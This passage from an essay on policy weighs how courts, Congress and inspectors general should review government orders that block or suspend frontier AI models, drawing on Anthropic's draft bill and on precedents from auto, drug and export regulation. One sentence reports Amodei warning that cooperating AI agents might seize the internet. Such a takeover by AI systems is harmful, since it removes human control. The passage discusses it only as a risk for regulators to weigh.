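Those critics mostly objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that officials must be able to take a model down first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with frontier AI would be impossible to undo. On this view, *H* in the comparison above is so large that even a small *p* justifies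 an immediate order.

Mowshowitz takes the risk of abuse of power seriously, calls the government's handling of Fable 5 terrible and ad hoc, and wants a formal procedure that developers could quickly challenge in court.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft by comparing it to workplace safety law, under which the Labor Department asks a federal judge to stop an imminent danger. Mowshowitz replied that the judge can issue that order without notifying the employer, so in practice the law comes close to letting the government act first. Such an order lasts at most five days. The two positions are probably closer than they sound, since a law that required a court order first would satisfy much of the demand for speed if a judge were on call overnight.

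The draft's instructions to the judge are harder to defend. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

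The judge must weigh *B* but is not instructed to weigh *H*. The judge would still consider the danger, because the government would have to prove an imminent risk. But a judge who found the evidence of risk barely sufficient might refuse the order because of the developer's losses. Adding one sentence that instructs the judge to weigh *H* too would fix this.

Amodei's views also point towards more discretion as AI becomes more dangerous. In the June essay, he accepts that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and might then need more aggressive rules. CNA reported that by September he was warning that AI agents working together might seize the whole internet in six months to a year. Anyone who believes that should give *H* a very high value and accept a prior hearing only if it takes hours.

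Another argument for discretion is that legal procedure moves too slowly for AI. When an agency writes a major rule, according to Mark and Scher, the White House may take up to 90 days to review the proposal, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review may take another 90 days. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time officials spend drafting the rule and answering comments. A complex rule may need 180 days for comment alone. By the end, the best models may have changed so much that the rule no longer makes sense.

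Courts cause only part of this delay. Officials do extra research because a judge may later ask whether the rule is arbitrary, but the longest fixed periods come from White House review and public comment. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from White House review, which it could do without limiting access to the courts.

Developers can also afford a lot of litigation, while a small agency may have only a few engineers who can explain a disputed test. Lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI against state AI laws show that suing can delay enforcement, but not reliably. In April, a magistrate judge put enforcement of Colorado's AI discrimination law on hold until a court ruled on xAI's planned request to block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). No judge had yet considered whether the law was valid, and Colorado's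 attorney general had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines.

xAI did worse elsewhere. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) refused to halt a state law immediately, because the company had waited nearly three months and asked only three days before the law took effect. A California court refused to block a law on disclosing training data, and xAI appealed, according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. These cases concerned general laws, so they are weak evidence about orders against a single model.

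Strict review of one power can also push officials towards using another. Cimino said that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If so, the draft would protect developers less than its ban on suspensions by other officials suggests. A Commerce Secretary who expected to lose before a judge could send another export letter, which is almost immune from review. So a strict court-first rule that officials could bypass might lead to fewer reviewed decisions than a more deferential rule that covered every power they could use.

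### What older fields can show

Nobody has yet measured how review affects an AI regulator. The evidence from other fields is uneven, and little of it concerns emergency orders.

American agencies usually win in court. In 1990 the law professors Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott published a study of a large sample of federal appeals court decisions. Courts upheld agencies in about 71% of cases shortly before *Chevron* (1984), the ruling that established the deference *Loper Bright* ended. A year later the figure was about 81%, which suggests that deference raised the rate, though other things may have changed too. When courts sent a decision back, the challenger eventually won major changes about 40% of the time.

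An Australian study by Robin Creyke and John McMillan found a higher figure, with about 60% of applicants eventually getting a favourable result after a court set aside a federal decision. Winning in court therefore often helps applicants even when the judge cannot replace the decision. But neither study shows how often regulators are wrong, because people tend to challenge decisions when they expect to win.

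Cases vary widely in length. A California judge suspended one of Anthropic's designations 17 days after the company sued, whereas Apple waited nearly three years between its designation under the Digital Markets Act and the General Court's judgment. Assuming the invented costs above and a five-day prior hearing, an immediate order would be worthwhile once the probability of danger reached 25% if review took 17 days. If review took three years, danger would have to be nearly certain, assuming the model still had value by then.

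The best-known evidence that lawsuits make regulators timid comes from car safety. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst's *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) describes how the federal agency that sets car safety standards wrote fewer new ones after courts rejected several in the 1970s, and relied more on recalls, which were easier to defend. An AI regulator could similarly wait for a model to cause an incident before acting, because a judge would find an incident more convincing than a forecast. But this is only one agency, and it also faced political opposition, so the courts may not be the only cause.

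Broader data are more reassuring. Jason and Susan Yackee studied federal rules issued between 1983 and 2006 and found little sign that procedural requirements had seriously slowed agencies down. Their data could not include rules that officials never tried to write, though these would account for most of the harm if officials had become timid. Conditions may also have changed since 2006. *The Bonfire of the Equities* (2024) argues that officials writing environmental rules must now plan for the Supreme Court to block a major rule soon after publication. This is a plausible reading of recent cases, but it does not show how many rules officials have weakened or dropped as a result.

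Export licensing offers evidence about the opposite risk, that officials explain their decisions badly when nobody can sue. ACUS found this in 1991, and noted that other trade and export statutes had operated successfully under the ordinary review rules, though it gave no figures. It did not recommend formal hearings for routine licence applications, because there were so many and exporters needed quick answers. A better test would compare the speed and quality of refusal letters from 2001 to 2018, when export controls ran mostly without the APA exemption, with those of letters written since, when the exemption has applied. A researcher would need access to the letters, and no such study seems to exist.

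Review can also leave poor incentives in place. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which is about agencies that use AI in their own decisions, warns that these agencies write "defensive documentation" for judges. It proposes that courts defer to agencies that have put their AI systems through serious audits. The same idea would suit a regulator that tests models. If an independent laboratory had repeated the test on Larkspur's model, a judge would have good reason to trust the result without understanding every detail.

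The evidence modestly supports the claim that review improves officials' reasons, and gives less support to the claim that it paralyses them. The evidence is too thin to show whether a regulator facing a possible catastrophe would hesitate for fear of a lawsuit.

### Releases that nobody contests

Because few people have standing to challenge a release, a regulator that wants to avoid court has a reason to approve doubtful models. But fear of blame could make it more cautious. Drug regulators have long complained that the public notices the victims of a harmful drug but not the patients who suffer because a useful one arrives late. An AI regulator would face similar blame after a disaster, so it is hard to predict which pressure would be stronger.

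A law can help catch mistaken approvals by letting outsiders petition the regulator to reconsider and requiring a written reply by a fixed date. Companies can abuse this right, as makers of brand-name drugs have done by using petitions to try to delay cheaper competitors. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti found that the Food and Drug Administration rejected about nine in ten petitions that could delay such competitors between 2011 and 2015. An AI law should therefore leave the approval in force while the regulator considers the petition, unless the petition reveals an urgent danger. That would remove most of the incentive for rivals to file weak petitions, but a petition would then rarely stop a dangerous release in time.

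Publishing the reasons for a decision would help more people. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish its review documents within 30 days, including a summary of disagreements among its own reviewers. An AI regulator could similarly publish which version of a model it tested, how many trials it ran and where its testers disagreed. Outside experts could then try to reproduce the results, although the regulator would have to withhold anything that would help an attacker.

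Current American arrangements are far from this. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticizes officials for negotiating the terms of the model's return in private and leaving no clear guidance for the next company. The public also cannot judge whether those terms made the model safe. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports on a nonprofit watchdog's lawsuit over what the group calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", but such lawsuits can only obtain records and cannot challenge the release itself.

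Congress can question an approval as easily as a block, and some committees can examine secret evidence. But its oversight may come too late for the people affected. Members of the House wrote to Lutnick six days after the June order, but a committee did not question the head of BIS until July, after the order had ended. Committees may also avoid the subject when the President's party controls them.

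The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might be able to override restrictions on models. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which a President who supported the restriction could veto. A rule that ended every restriction after a fixed period unless Congress renewed it would avoid the veto, but it could also allow a dangerous model to be released because Congress was deadlocked.

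Inspectors general, who investigate their own departments, can read classified files and interview the staff who ran a test. They can also examine releases that nobody has challenged and look for patterns across many decisions, such as faster approvals for the President's allies. But they usually work too slowly to affect the decision they are investigating. For example, two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people before the Transportation Department's inspector general published detailed criticism of how regulators had certified the plane.

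The independence of inspectors general is also limited. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without giving Congress the notice that the law requires. A federal judge later held that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

A blocked developer still needs a court, because none of these checks can order officials to restore a model. But courts cannot replace the checks, because some questions are not theirs to decide. In the Pentagon case, Judge Lin said that disputes about surveillance and autonomous weapons were not for the court to resolve, as the Cato Institute noted in a separate commentary. How much risk the public should accept from a new model is a similar question, so a judge may have to leave a bad decision in place if officials followed the law. For people who fear a release, published reasons are probably the most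 useful of these checks, because they can expose a mistake while there is still time to correct it. But unless Congress gives a public body the right to challenge approvals, the regulator that made the mistake will decide whether to correct it.
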